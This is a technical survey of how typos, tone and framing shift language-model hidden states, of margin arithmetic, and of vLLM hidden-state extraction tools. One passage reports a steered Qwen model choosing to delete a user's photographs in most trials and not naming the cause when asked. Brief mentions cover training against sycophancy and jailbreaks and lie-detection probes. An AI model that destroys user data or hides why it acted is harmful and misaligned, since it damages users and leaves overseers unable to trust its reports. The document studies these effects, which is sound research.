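Models represent emotional tone, whether or not it affects their accuracy. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify six emotions from the last token's hidden state. On Twitter messages, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B never got above 57% when the prompt contained only the message, but reached 81% when it also asked for the emotion. On two of the other datasets, asking for the emotion made little difference to the best result. The last token's hidden state may therefore hold less information about tone when the user asks about something else.

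Maheswaran and Desarkar also calculated a direction for each emotion, and directions from one dataset worked on the others with little loss of accuracy. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) studies emotional structure in hidden states across layers, datasets and languages. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), a probe could still detect the user's emotion from hidden states well into the model's reply, especially when the emotion was negative. The probe may have relied partly on the reply's wording, since a sympathetic reply suggests that the user was upset.

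Hidden states can have a tone direction even when tone doesn't disturb the task. Suppose a hidden state is $(6, 8, 0)$, where the third coordinate records rudeness, and later layers use only the first coordinate to select "Tbilisi" or "Atlanta". An insult changes the state to $(6, 8, 5)$. A probe can detect the insult perfectly, but the choice of city stays the same. The model may still use the third coordinate for something else, such as adding an apology.

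*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding an emotion direction to the hidden states shifted the tone of generated text, but that pushing towards anger could make the text incoherent. This may be because the push moves hidden states outside the range the model normally produces. A drop in accuracy after such a push wouldn't show that an ordinary rude prompt also lowers accuracy.

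The effect also depends on the task. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added a "pain" direction to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B and gave the model two buttons, one to delete a user's photographs and one to turn on a desk lamp. The model chose to delete the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% under a "sadness" direction. When asked what had changed, it didn't name pain in any of 2,880 trials, although a probe could identify the condition from its hidden states. The added vectors were 0.3 to 1.5 times as long as a typical hidden state, and an insult in a prompt may move the state much less in the pain direction.

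Dokme and colleagues measured the shift that emotional wording itself causes. In four kinds of model, the cosine distance from the original problem was three to four times as large for emotional versions as for neutralized versions and paraphrases. Cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle between hidden states, so the emotional versions moved them only about 1.7 to 2 times as far. The measurement averaged the final layer over all tokens, so it includes the hidden states of the emotional words themselves. Repeating it at the closing marker, as David and colleagues did for typos, would show how much of the shift reaches the end of the prompt.

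### Two framings of one question

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, changed the task's framing instead of its tone. They asked Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B either which option in a multiple-choice question was correct or which options were incorrect. They ended both prompts with a token that the models had never seen in training and recorded its hidden state. The states for the two framings were mixed in the early layers, clearly separate in the middle layers and less clearly separate near the last layer.

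The two prompts call for different replies, so some separation is to be expected. If B is correct, one reply should name B and the other A, C and D, and the last-token hidden state helps to determine which letter comes first. Polite and rude requests for the same capital call for the same answer, so the separation in *StateSwap* is weak evidence about the effect of tone.

Gao and colleagues also swapped the new token's hidden states between the two prompts, in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen and 21 to 40 of GLM. This raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.4 points in all eight comparisons (two models, two sets of questions and two framings). The gain in both directions is odd, because if one framing simply produced a better state, one of the two swaps should have lowered accuracy. The swap may instead combine useful information from both prompts, since the rest of each prompt keeps its original framing. Replacing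 the states with zeros or random values changed the replies much more, so the content of the swapped states seems to matter.

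## Whether a shift in hidden states changes the answer

A typo or an insult can move the last-token hidden state a long way without changing the reply. At the end of the model, the arithmetic is simple enough to state exactly when a shift changes the next token.

### The margin between two tokens

Let $h$ be the last-token hidden state after the final normalization. The unembedding matrix has one row $w_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, and the score of token $i$ is $w_i \cdot h$. If the model prefers token $a$ to token $b$, the margin between them is

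$$m = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h$$

A perturbation adds a displacement $x$ to $h$, so the new margin is

$$m' = m + (w_a - w_b)\cdot x$$

Token $b$ overtakes $a$ when the second term is negative and larger in size than $m$. Only the part of the displacement along $w_a - w_b$ affects the choice between these two tokens.

In the earlier three-coordinate example, $h = (6, 8, 0)$ and $h' = (6, 6.4, 4.8)$. Let $a$ be "Tbilisi" and $b$ be "Atlanta", and pretend each is a single token. If the difference vector is $(0, 1, -1)$, the margin falls from 8 to $6.4 - 4.8 = 1.6$, and the answer is still Tbilisi. If it is $(0, 1, -1.5)$, the margin falls from 8 to $6.4 - 7.2 = -0.8$, and the answer becomes Atlanta. The displacement, the 29° rotation and the original margin are the same in both cases.

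Dividing the margin by the length of the difference vector gives the length of the shortest displacement that could change the answer. This minimum is 5.66 for the first difference vector and 4.44 for the second. The actual displacement has length 5.06, so with the first vector, no displacement of that length could have changed the answer. With the second, whether the answer changes depends on the displacement's direction. For instance, a displacement of $(5.06, 0, 0)$ would leave the margin at 8.

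In a real vocabulary, the preferred token has a margin over each of perhaps 100,000 others, and the model's choice changes as soon as one of those margins turns negative. A lower-scoring token can take a smaller displacement to reach than the token with the second-highest score. If the margin over the second-highest token is 2 and the difference vector has length 0.5, reaching that token takes a displacement of at least 4. For a third token with a margin of 3 and a difference vector of length 1, the minimum is 3.

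### A smaller margin with the same answer

A perturbation may leave the answer unchanged but make it much less probable. If Tbilisi and Atlanta were the only two tokens, a margin of 8 would give Tbilisi a probability of 99.97%, and a margin of 1.6 would give it 83%. A program that always takes the most probable token would print Tbilisi both times, but one that samples tokens according to their probabilities would print Atlanta about one time in six after the perturbation.

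Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, measured this kind of change with physics problems that contain an irrelevant detail. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of an object and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer, 36 joules, for all four floor areas they tried. But the probability of that answer fell by almost two thirds (a drop of 1.03 in log-probability) when the floor area changed from 10 m² to 80 m².

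They built 155 such sets of four problems and used algebra software to check that the detail couldn't affect the answer. They called a set sensitive if the log-probability of the correct answer was at least 0.5 lower in any of the other versions than in the first. Of the 140 sets in the main test, 70 were sensitive for Qwen and 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, with only 25 in common. The effect was largest when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one problem with an answer of 6.928, an irrelevant 6.9 lowered the log-probability by about 10, which leaves the correct answer a probability of at most 1 in 20,000, so the model had probably switched to another number.

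A linear probe on Qwen's last-token hidden state at layer 18 predicted which sets were sensitive, with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier that used only the entropy of the next-token probabilities reached 0.727, and Mishra and colleagues treat the two as about equal. It makes sense that entropy predicts sensitivity, because high entropy often goes with small margins, which are easier to overturn. The hidden state may therefore add little to the output probabilities as a predictor of how fragile an answer is.

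For 20 strongly sensitive sets, switching off four attention heads in layer 16 more than cancelled the drop in log-probability. The average recovery was 1.87, where 1 means that the drop is gone. Random changes of the same size recovered 0.02. The overshoot suggests that switching off these heads does something besides blocking the irrelevant number.

### Earlier layers and longer answers

The margin condition is exact only after the last layer. A displacement at layer 16 passes through the later layers, which can shrink it, enlarge it or change its direction. Those layers can also add a new displacement at the last position, because they use hidden states from other positions, including that of the misspelled word.

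The condition also applies to only one token. If a typo changes the first token from "Tbilisi" to "The", the reply may still be "The capital is Tbilisi". Two replies may also both begin with "The" and name different cities. David and colleagues therefore had a judge compare whole replies. Researchers could in principle check the margin at every step of a reply, but once two replies differ by one token, the model is continuing two different texts.

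For earlier layers, Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use an approximation. Let $g$ be the gradient, which records how fast the log-probability of the correct answer changes as each coordinate of the hidden state moves. For a small displacement $x$, the change in log-probability is about $g \cdot x$, so its size is at most about

$$\|g\|\,\|x\|$$

Liu and Chu put 500 questions from each of several datasets into 12 templates with the same meaning and tested small models from four families. In Llama-3.2-3B, the displacement between templates grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but its product with the displacement still rose. They conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, unlike an image classifier they tested, which pulled images of the same class together.

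The comparison with the image classifier is shaky. The image vectors were rescaled to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A displacement of 70 can't come from vectors rescaled this way, and some of the growth may reflect hidden states getting longer from layer to layer. A rising upper limit also doesn't mean that the actual change rises, because the limit ignores direction. Finally, the approximation works only for small displacements, and these may be too large.

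Their intervention is better evidence. Forcing the displacement to zero at a chosen layer consistently reduced the model's sensitivity to the template, so the shifts contribute to the differences in output. This fits the recoveries that Labiosa and colleagues got by patching clean hidden states into runs with typos.

### How much disturbance a prediction tolerates

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a single number for how far the final hidden state can move before the prediction changes significantly. They call it the Token Constraint Bound. If $o$ is the list of next-token probabilities, a small displacement $x$ changes it by about $Jx$, where the matrix $J$ records how fast each probability changes with each coordinate of $h$. The length of that change is at most $\|J\|_F\|x\|$. To keep it below a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, the displacement must be no longer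 than

$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{\|J\|_F} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i o_i^2\,\|w_i - \mu\|^2}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_i o_i w_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the unembedding rows, weighted by probability. One forward pass supplies everything in the formula, so running a perturbed prompt is unnecessary.

However, $\delta$ can differ greatly from the distance to a different answer. If the vocabulary contains only Tbilisi and Atlanta, the difference vector is $(0, 1, -1)$ and the margin is 8, then $\delta$ is about 1,490 with $\epsilon = 1$, the value that Liu and colleagues use throughout. But a displacement of 5.66 in the right direction changes the answer. When the model is nearly certain, small movements hardly affect the probabilities, and the formula extends this to large ones. The opposite error occurs when the two cities are tied, because $\delta$ is 2 even though the smallest movement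 toward either city decides the answer.

The formula also gives high values when the model is undecided among many tokens, because each squared probability is then tiny. On 309 varied prompts, $\delta$ had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens (1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities) and −0.40 with the margin between the top two tokens. So the bound tended to be higher where the margin was smaller, the opposite of what is needed to predict a change of answer. On 360 prompts chosen for high confidence, the correlation with the margin was 0.62. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing confident predictions with each other than with unconfident ones.

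Liu and colleagues also used the bound to improve prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. For MMLU questions on which the model's accuracy or $\delta$ was low or unstable, they revised the instructions and examples to raise both. Accuracy rose from 40% to 70%, and the relative loss of accuracy under small changes such as paraphrases and synonyms fell from 30% to 10%. But they also selected for accuracy, so the gain in robustness may have little to do with $\delta$. Results also tend to improve on a second try when questions are chosen because the first result was bad. In a fairer comparison with prompts chosen to make the correct answer more probable, average accuracy was nearly equal (72% and 70%), but worst-case accuracy under perturbation was 65% with $\delta$ and 40% without it.

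The answer can be wrong even when the bound $\delta$ is high. One of their maths problems asks how many branches Felix trimmed per tree, and the model solved it every time. When they added the irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week, accuracy fell to zero and $\delta$ rose from 8.2 to 47. With a different instruction and no worked examples, the answer was still wrong and $\delta$ was about 49,000. They measured $\delta$ just before the final number, after the model had written out its reasoning. By then it probably only had to copy the result, so the prediction was stable even though the reasoning was wrong.

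None of these studies combined the two quantities in the margin condition by projecting the displacement that a typo causes onto the difference between the two leading tokens. For the first token of a reply, this would take little more work than measuring an angle.

### Heads that name the task

The margin shows whether an answer changes, but not which computation changed it. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for an explanation in the attention heads. It studies 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or the opposite of a word. Some prompts gave an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") and others gave examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). On opposites, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied fourfold depending on the prompt.

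To find heads that represent the task, the researchers multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the final hidden state, and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens. They counted a head as a "lexical task head" if, in at least 10% of the prompts of a given style, at least one of those tokens was on a list of words describing the task. One head in layer 16 of Llama produced "cities" for the capitals task and "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker.

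The same head also produced "cities" when the prompt contained only pairs of countries and capitals, which suggests that it doesn't just copy the word "city" from an instruction. On average, the two prompt styles shared 73% of these heads.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the heads affect the answer. They averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts for a task, multiplied the averages by a scaling factor and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of the performance, depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have the same effect.

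Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the strength of their output as the researchers added examples to the prompt. Extra examples also help in other ways, so this correlation is weak evidence by itself. But boosting the heads also corrected some prompts that had failed, and it raised the score that later heads gave to the correct answer. In terms of the margin, the task heads seem to help move the final hidden state towards the right token. The effect varies so much in size between tasks that the heads can explain only part of the difference between prompts.

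The method can also miss heads that represent a task in a form that doesn't translate into words, and its results depend on the list of words. The scaling factor also affects what the model writes. When the researchers boosted the heads for "Python" partway through a JavaScript program, a moderate factor made the model switch languages, but a larger one made it repeat the word "Python".

Ambiguous prompts gave a clearer result. In one test, the model had to pick a number from a pair by following examples. When the examples were $[2, 5] \to 2$ and $[3, 4] \to 4$, the rule had to be "take the even number", and the model followed it 94% of the time. When the second example was $[4, 3] \to 4$, the rule could also be "take the first number", and the model never picked the intended even number. It presumably took the first number, which fits the examples just as well, so it is somewhat unfair to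 count this as a failure.

The ambiguous examples activated fewer heads for the even-number task and more for the first-number task. These head labels are uncertain, because the "even number" heads mostly produced words like "pair" and "two", which might describe the lists rather than the rule. Still, competition between two tasks could plausibly explain how a model might answer "What is the capital of Georgia?" with either Tbilisi or Atlanta. None of these experiments used typos or changes of tone, which may affect the answer in other ways.

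### Moving the hidden states back

If shifts in hidden states cause errors, reversing the shifts should reduce errors. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, tested this on three classification tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive. They used Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, an older Google model. For each instruction, they searched for the character edits or word replacements that lowered accuracy most, so accuracy fell further than it would with ordinary typing errors.

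For their alignment method, they added small adapters to the model and trained them on 2,900 pairs of clean and perturbed texts to reduce the cosine distance between the two hidden representations at the middle layer. The main alternative was self-denoising, in which the model first rewrites the damaged instruction and then follows the corrected one. The table shows the share of accuracy lost with each method.

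| Method | Character edits | Word replacements | Average reduction in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% | – |
| Alignment at the middle layer | 5.3% | 11.3% | 33.8% |
| Self-denoising, once | 1.6% | 13.0% | 41.7% |
| Self-denoising, up to five times | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44.3% |
| Repeated self-denoising by a fine-tuned model | 3.0% | 7.2% | 59.2% |

Alignment came last on average, mainly because of the character edits. On replaced words, it did better than self-denoising without fine-tuning. A misspelled word usually keeps enough letters to reconstruct the original, but a wrong synonym looks like normal text, so the model may not detect the error.

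Self-denoising also removes shifts, and more thoroughly than alignment does, so comparing the two methods doesn't show that shifts matter less than the text itself. If the model restores the original instruction exactly, the hidden states match the clean ones at every layer and position. Alignment targets only one layer, and later layers can still pick up traces of the damage at other positions.

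Cosine distance is also a crude target because it doesn't distinguish shifts that affect the answer from those that don't. Suppose a typo displaces the final hidden state by $(3, -1.6, 4.8)$ and the difference vector is $(0, 1, -1.5)$. Training that removes only the first coordinate of the displacement shortens it from 5.9 to 5.1 but leaves the margin at −0.8, so the answer is still wrong. Alignment could therefore reduce cosine distance but correct few answers. It may also have failed to bring the hidden states much closer on new instructions, in which case the result reflects the training more than the effect of the shifts on the answer.

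The partial success of alignment doesn't prove that the middle-layer shift caused the errors. Training changes the model's weights, and the adapters may have helped it handle damaged text in some other way. General improvement at the tasks is a less likely explanation, because accuracy with clean instructions hardly changed.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared the loss of accuracy with the similarity between the clean and perturbed instructions, which they measured using vectors from a separate embedding model. Accuracy fell more when the instructions were less similar, with correlations of −0.70 for character edits and −0.55 for word replacements. Similarity was therefore a useful but imprecise predictor of the loss, accounting for roughly half of its variation for character edits and 30% for word replacements.

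Later work suggests that one layer may be too few. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to have the same residual stream on a prompt surrounded by misleading text as on the clean prompt. It concludes that matching all layers works better than matching one, although matching every token position made training go wrong. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the choice between matching hidden states and matching outputs as one design decision among several. Matching outputs would avoid penalising shifts in hidden states that don't affect the answer.

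Both kinds of training are suitable only when the two prompts should get the same answer, so they suit typos such as "Geotgia" but not edits that make a question ambiguous.

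## Getting hidden states out of inference engines

To measure a shift in hidden states, researchers need software that returns those states, and the programs that run models fastest were built to return text. What a researcher can read depends on the kind of access:

| Access | What a researcher can read | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| A research library running open weights, such as Transformers | Hidden states, attention weights, gradients, token probabilities | Speed, and support for the largest models |
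| An inference engine running open weights, such as vLLM | Text, token probabilities, and any internal values that the engine or a plugin saves | Attention weights |
| A commercial service | Text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens | All hidden states |

(Open weights are trained parameters that the developer has published, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model.)

For a few hundred short prompts, a research library is enough, because each prompt takes only one forward pass. An inference engine is worth setting up for long replies, very large models, or a probe that has to run in a live service. When Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, added a vector to a small model's hidden states, the run took about 25 seconds with Transformers and 2.7 seconds with vLLM.

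### Why fast engines keep so little

A busy engine needs most of its GPU memory for the keys and values of ongoing conversations, so it reuses the rest quickly. Once layer 6 has read layer 5's output, for example, the engine can overwrite that output. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that keeping layer outputs longer leaves less memory for the conversations.

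Attention weights are harder to extract, because a fast engine never has the full set in memory. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers). For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, each head has a table of 64 million weights, about half of them zero because no position attends to later ones. At two bytes per weight, the tables together would take about 131 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. Engines avoid storing them by using fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and a fused kernel combines several steps. The fused attention kernel computes the weights for a small block of tokens, uses them to update the output, and discards them before starting on the next block.

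The third obstacle is precompiled execution. Engines record a fixed sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, and replay it for each step without going back to Python. An ordinary hook is Python code that runs between two operations, so it can't run during a replay, and the engine has to switch to slower execution to use it. On Qwen3-1.7B, Yu and colleagues found that capturing values with Python-style hooks slowed the generation of a token by 64%, while a method that works inside the recorded sequence slowed it by 5%.

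Capturing a value can also change the model's output. Compilers merge neighbouring operations, so an intermediate result may never reach the GPU's main memory. A hook forces the GPU to write it there, often rounded to 16 bits. In Yu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-0.6B, most capture points left the output identical to the last bit, but capturing queries and keys in bfloat16 altered it slightly. It's therefore sensible to use the same hooks for clean and perturbed prompts.

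### What vLLM returns now

Many researchers still write that vLLM exposes no hidden states. In a master's thesis from May 2026, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert gives this as the reason for using Transformers. A forum answer, *Customized Model Generation Verification*, says that the vLLM maintainers had not accepted a feature that exposes them.

That is out of date. fynnsu (2026) submitted the feature on 3 February 2026 in the code proposal *Add hidden states extraction system*, and the maintainers merged it on 2 March. The account belongs to Fynn Schmitt-Ulms, who later described the design. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, also by Schmitt-Ulms, gives version 0.18.0 as the first release with the feature, but vLLM's example script *Extract Hidden States* is already in the documentation for 0.17.0.

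The feature borrows from speculative decoding, a method for speeding up generation. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Some draft models work better when they receive hidden states from the large model, so vLLM already had a route for passing these along. Extraction uses that route as follows:

1. vLLM loads a dummy draft model, which receives the hidden states of the layers that the user has chosen.
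2. The dummy model does no drafting. It copies the hidden states into its own cache, which vLLM manages like the cache of keys and values.
3. A connector, a component that normally moves cached keys and values elsewhere, writes the hidden states to a file along with the token IDs.

A cache built for keys and values also suits hidden states because both have one entry per token and layer, and each entry depends only on that token and the ones before it.

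The files can be large. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that the hidden states from four layers of Qwen3-8B take 268 MB for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. The feature saves every token of the prompt, although a study of the last token needs only 32 kB. Researchers can use the token IDs in the file to check that the last row belongs to the marker they meant to measure.

At launch, the feature saved hidden states for the prompt only. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* page for version 0.23.0 lists no way to save them for generated tokens. The newer edition adds an option for this, which is off by default. According to both editions, users should switch off chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt into pieces. The output still contains no attention weights, queries or keys.

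vLLM returns the last layer's output before the final normalization, while Transformers returns it after normalization for models such as Llama. For Llama-3.1-8B, "layer 32" is therefore a different vector in each program. Confusing the two could reverse a conclusion about typos, as it could have for OLMo-2-7B. Applying the model's own final normalization to vLLM's output makes the two vectors comparable.

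### Plugins that capture more

Native extraction is too limited for much of the research on attention heads. Ko and Chen surveyed more than 600 papers from six AI conferences and estimate that it could support about 12% of them. They estimate that vLLM Hook could support all of them, but they developed that plugin themselves.

Version 1 of the plugin, described by Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, can save hidden states or change them during generation. It can also save queries and keys, from which researchers can recompute the attention weights that the fused kernel discarded:

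$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_i$ is a head's query at position $i$, $k_j$ is its key at position $j$, and $d$ is the length of these vectors. Many models rotate queries and keys to mark their positions, and the formula needs the rotated versions. Computing the last token's attention weights takes only one query per head and all the keys. In the 8,000-token example, this gives 8,000 weights per head instead of 64 million. It also keeps the heads separate, so their differences don't cancel out in an average. The plugin can also save only the last token's hidden state. According to IBM's project page, *vLLM.hook*, the time needed to save it doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

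DMI-Lib, built by Yu and colleagues, covers more of the model. At each capture point, it inserts a small GPU operation that copies the value into a separate buffer and lets the model continue. Another process then moves the copies off the GPU. For Qwen3-4B, ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* counts about 438 DMI-Lib captures per forward pass, compared with 37 hidden-state tensors from vLLM's own feature. The DMI-Lib captures include queries, keys, values, and the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward layers. DMI-Lib can't save attention weights under fused kernels either.

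vLLM-Lens, a plugin from the UK AI Security Institute, reads and alters only the residual stream, but it can split a model across many machines. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on Kimi-K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, using four machines with four GPUs each. Processing 371 test conversations took less than four and a half minutes.

| Tool | What it captures | Reported cost | Largest model in its tests or examples |
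|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's own feature | Hidden states | Reads prompts 20–42% more slowly | 8 billion parameters |
| vLLM Hook | Hidden states, queries, keys | About 1% more time in one detection task | 8 billion |
| DMI-Lib | Hidden states, queries, keys, values, feed-forward values, token scores | 0.4–6.8% more time in batch tests, about 6% in live serving | 14 billion |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | About 20% slower than plain vLLM | About 1 trillion |

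The overhead figures come from different workloads, so the table doesn't rank the tools. For vLLM Hook, the 1% increase (from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds) was for a check on selected attention heads. Yu and colleagues saved every layer's hidden states with an earlier version of the plugin, and the wait for the first token rose from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds. That version used Python hooks, which prevented the use of CUDA graphs. Version 1 works inside the graphs by default, and Ko and colleagues describe its overhead as small without giving a figure.

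ProjectDMX, which makes a competing tool, tested vLLM's own feature in *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*. The slowdown was 20% for a single prompt and 42% for batches of 32, which would rarely matter in a study of a few thousand prompts. The time needed to learn a tool and the risk of misreading its layer numbers probably matter more to most researchers.

### Generating with one program and reading with another

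The common workaround is to generate the replies with a fast engine and then run the text through Transformers to read the hidden states. Klassert did this with four open models, including GPT-OSS-20B and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1. Klassert used vLLM to generate ten programs for each coding problem, or over 10,000 per model on one benchmark, and then ran each prompt and its reply through the same model in a single forward pass, one pair at a time to avoid padding.

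Because attention is causal, running a model on text it has generated should reproduce the hidden states from generation, except for rounding errors.

However, the replay must use the same tokens as the original run. A model may generate "probable" as two tokens, "prob" and "able", but a tokenizer that reads the saved text will probably turn the word into a single token. The replayed hidden states would then belong to a different token sequence. Saving the token IDs instead of the text avoids this. The prompt's chat template must also match exactly, since an engine's server may apply its own.

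Klassert compared the token probabilities that vLLM and Transformers gave for identical tokens and found small but significant differences. These don't show how much the hidden states differed, because many changes in the hidden states barely affect the probabilities. The probes still predicted whether a program was correct, with an AUROC of 0.90 in the best settings. But Klassert trained and tested them on replayed states, so the result doesn't show how well they would work on states taken directly from vLLM. A probe for a live service should be trained on hidden states from the engine that the service uses.

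Schmitt-Ulms gives such mismatches as one reason for building extraction into vLLM. The mismatches also affect Lee and Lee's study of Korean typos, which used both programs. The study's probes compared clean and misspelled questions within one program, so the mismatch can't explain why the probes succeeded. But it could slightly obscure the relationship between a question's hidden state and whether the model answered it correctly.

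### Why the numbers differ

Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. In bfloat16, the numbers just above 256 are 258 and 260. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which the computer rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 again gives 256. But if it adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and then 258. (GPUs usually add in higher precision and round at the end, which makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them.)

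Two engines may add the same numbers in different orders. A single engine can also change the order depending on the GPU type, the number of GPUs or the other prompts in the batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran one prompt through Qwen3-235B 1,000 times. The model always took its most probable token, yet it produced 80 different replies.

An engine's results can also depend on whether it is reading a prompt or generating tokens. *Vosti* (2026), a study of repeatable inference, found that the SGLang engine uses different attention algorithms for the two, and their results don't match bit for bit. This affects replays, which read text that the engine originally generated. It doesn't affect the last-token hidden state of a prompt, because both programs compute that while reading.

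The number format greatly affects how much a model's output varies when the hardware setup or batch size changes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this variation in the probability of the top token. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was roughly 5 to 11 times as large in bfloat16 as in FP16, another 16-bit format. FP16 keeps three more binary digits and so rounds eight times more finely, which is consistent with this result.

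Some models are also noisier than others. Karvonen and colleagues compared vLLM with Transformers on three models by measuring small differences in which tokens were chosen. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the gap between the programs hardly affected the researchers' ability to detect a wrongly configured model. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gap was about as large as the effect of storing cached keys and values in 8 bits instead of 16. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks. A rounding error could plausibly change which networks process a token, so the hidden state would come from different weights.

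### Setting a noise floor

Small shifts need a stricter version of the control that runs the clean prompt twice. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Use one engine, version, number format and GPU type for both versions of every prompt.
2. Run each clean prompt several times while varying whatever can't be fixed, such as the other prompts in the batch.
3. Measure the shift between these identical prompts in the same way as for typos, at the same layer and token.
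4. Take a high percentile of these shifts, such as the 99th, as the floor for judging a single prompt.

Rounding noise also inflates the shifts that do exceed the floor. If $x$ is the true displacement and $n$ is noise that is unrelated to it and averages to zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x + n\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|n\|^2$$

For example, if the measured displacement is typically 5 and the noise is 3, the true displacement is about 4, because $25 - 9 = 16$. If the measured displacement is 3.1 with the same noise, the estimated true displacement is only about 0.8, and a slight error in the noise value could reduce that estimate to zero.

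The formula doesn't cover a consistent difference between two programs. If hidden states from Transformers are always slightly offset in the same direction from those from vLLM, the offset mostly cancels when both versions of the prompt go through the same program. If the clean prompts go through one program and the misspelled ones through the other, the displacement includes the whole offset. Averaging over more prompts won't remove it, and a probe could learn to recognise the program instead of the typo.

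Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler standard, the measured effect of a small technical change that users would accept. If storing the cached keys and values in 8 bits moves the hidden states as far as a typo does, the typo's shift is probably too small to matter in practice, though it may still be real.

Rounding is unlikely to explain the larger shifts in the research on typos. A single rounding to bfloat16 changes each coordinate by at most 0.4%, which turns the vector by at most 0.23°. Errors build up over dozens of layers, but the 4.7° that David and colleagues measured ten tokens after a typo is about 20 times that limit. Weaker effects need more caution, because a small offset between batches could produce an effect as weak as that of deleting spaces in Korean questions. The easiest way to rule out rounding is to repeat some of the prompts in 32-bit precision and check that the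 shift stays the same.

### Services that return only text

With a closed service, researchers can still test whether a typo changes the replies, but a single pair of replies isn't enough, since the same prompt can produce different ones. They need several replies to each version, to see whether replies differ more between the versions than within each one. Karvonen and colleagues describe a method called Model Equality Testing, which compares a service's replies with those of a trusted copy of the model. It can also compare replies to two versions of a prompt. The underlying measure is

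$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a, a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b, b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a, b)$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are replies to the clean prompt, $b$ and $b'$ are replies to the misspelled one, and $k$ measures how similar two texts are. Suppose $k$ is 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise. If the clean prompt produces "Tbilisi" 90% of the time and "Atlanta" 10%, and the misspelled one produces them 60% and 40% of the time, the result is $0.82 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.58 = 0.18$. Shuffling the replies between the groups many times shows how large a value chance alone would produce.

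A difference in replies shows that the edit mattered but not where in the model it acted. When the replies don't differ, we can infer little about the hidden states, as the misspelled phishing request showed.

Changes on the provider's side can look like effects of the prompt. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that detected unannounced updates to models and infrastructure. It also shows that numerical deviations affect ordinary text enough to identify the system that ran the model. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. If researchers collected replies to clean prompts before such a change and replies to misspelled prompts after it, they might attribute the difference to the typos. Sending both versions of the prompts in random order over the same period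 avoids this.

Token probabilities, where a service offers them, are more sensitive than text. If the service reports them without adjustment, the margin between two tokens follows directly:

$$\ln p_a - \ln p_b = (w_a - w_b) \cdot h$$

Subtracting the clean prompt's margin from the misspelled prompt's margin gives $(w_a - w_b) \cdot x$, the change in the margin. This change would show a fall in the probability of "Tbilisi" even if every reply still named it.

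But this gives only a narrow view of the hidden state. Twenty token probabilities give 19 independent margins, while the vector has thousands of coordinates. Researchers outside the company usually don't know the directions $w_a - w_b$, and the margins contain no direct information about earlier layers. If the model generates long reasoning before its answer, the probabilities at the answer also depend on that reasoning. The probabilities don't show whether the answer is right, since a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer. Klassert cites this poor calibration as a reason to study hidden states.

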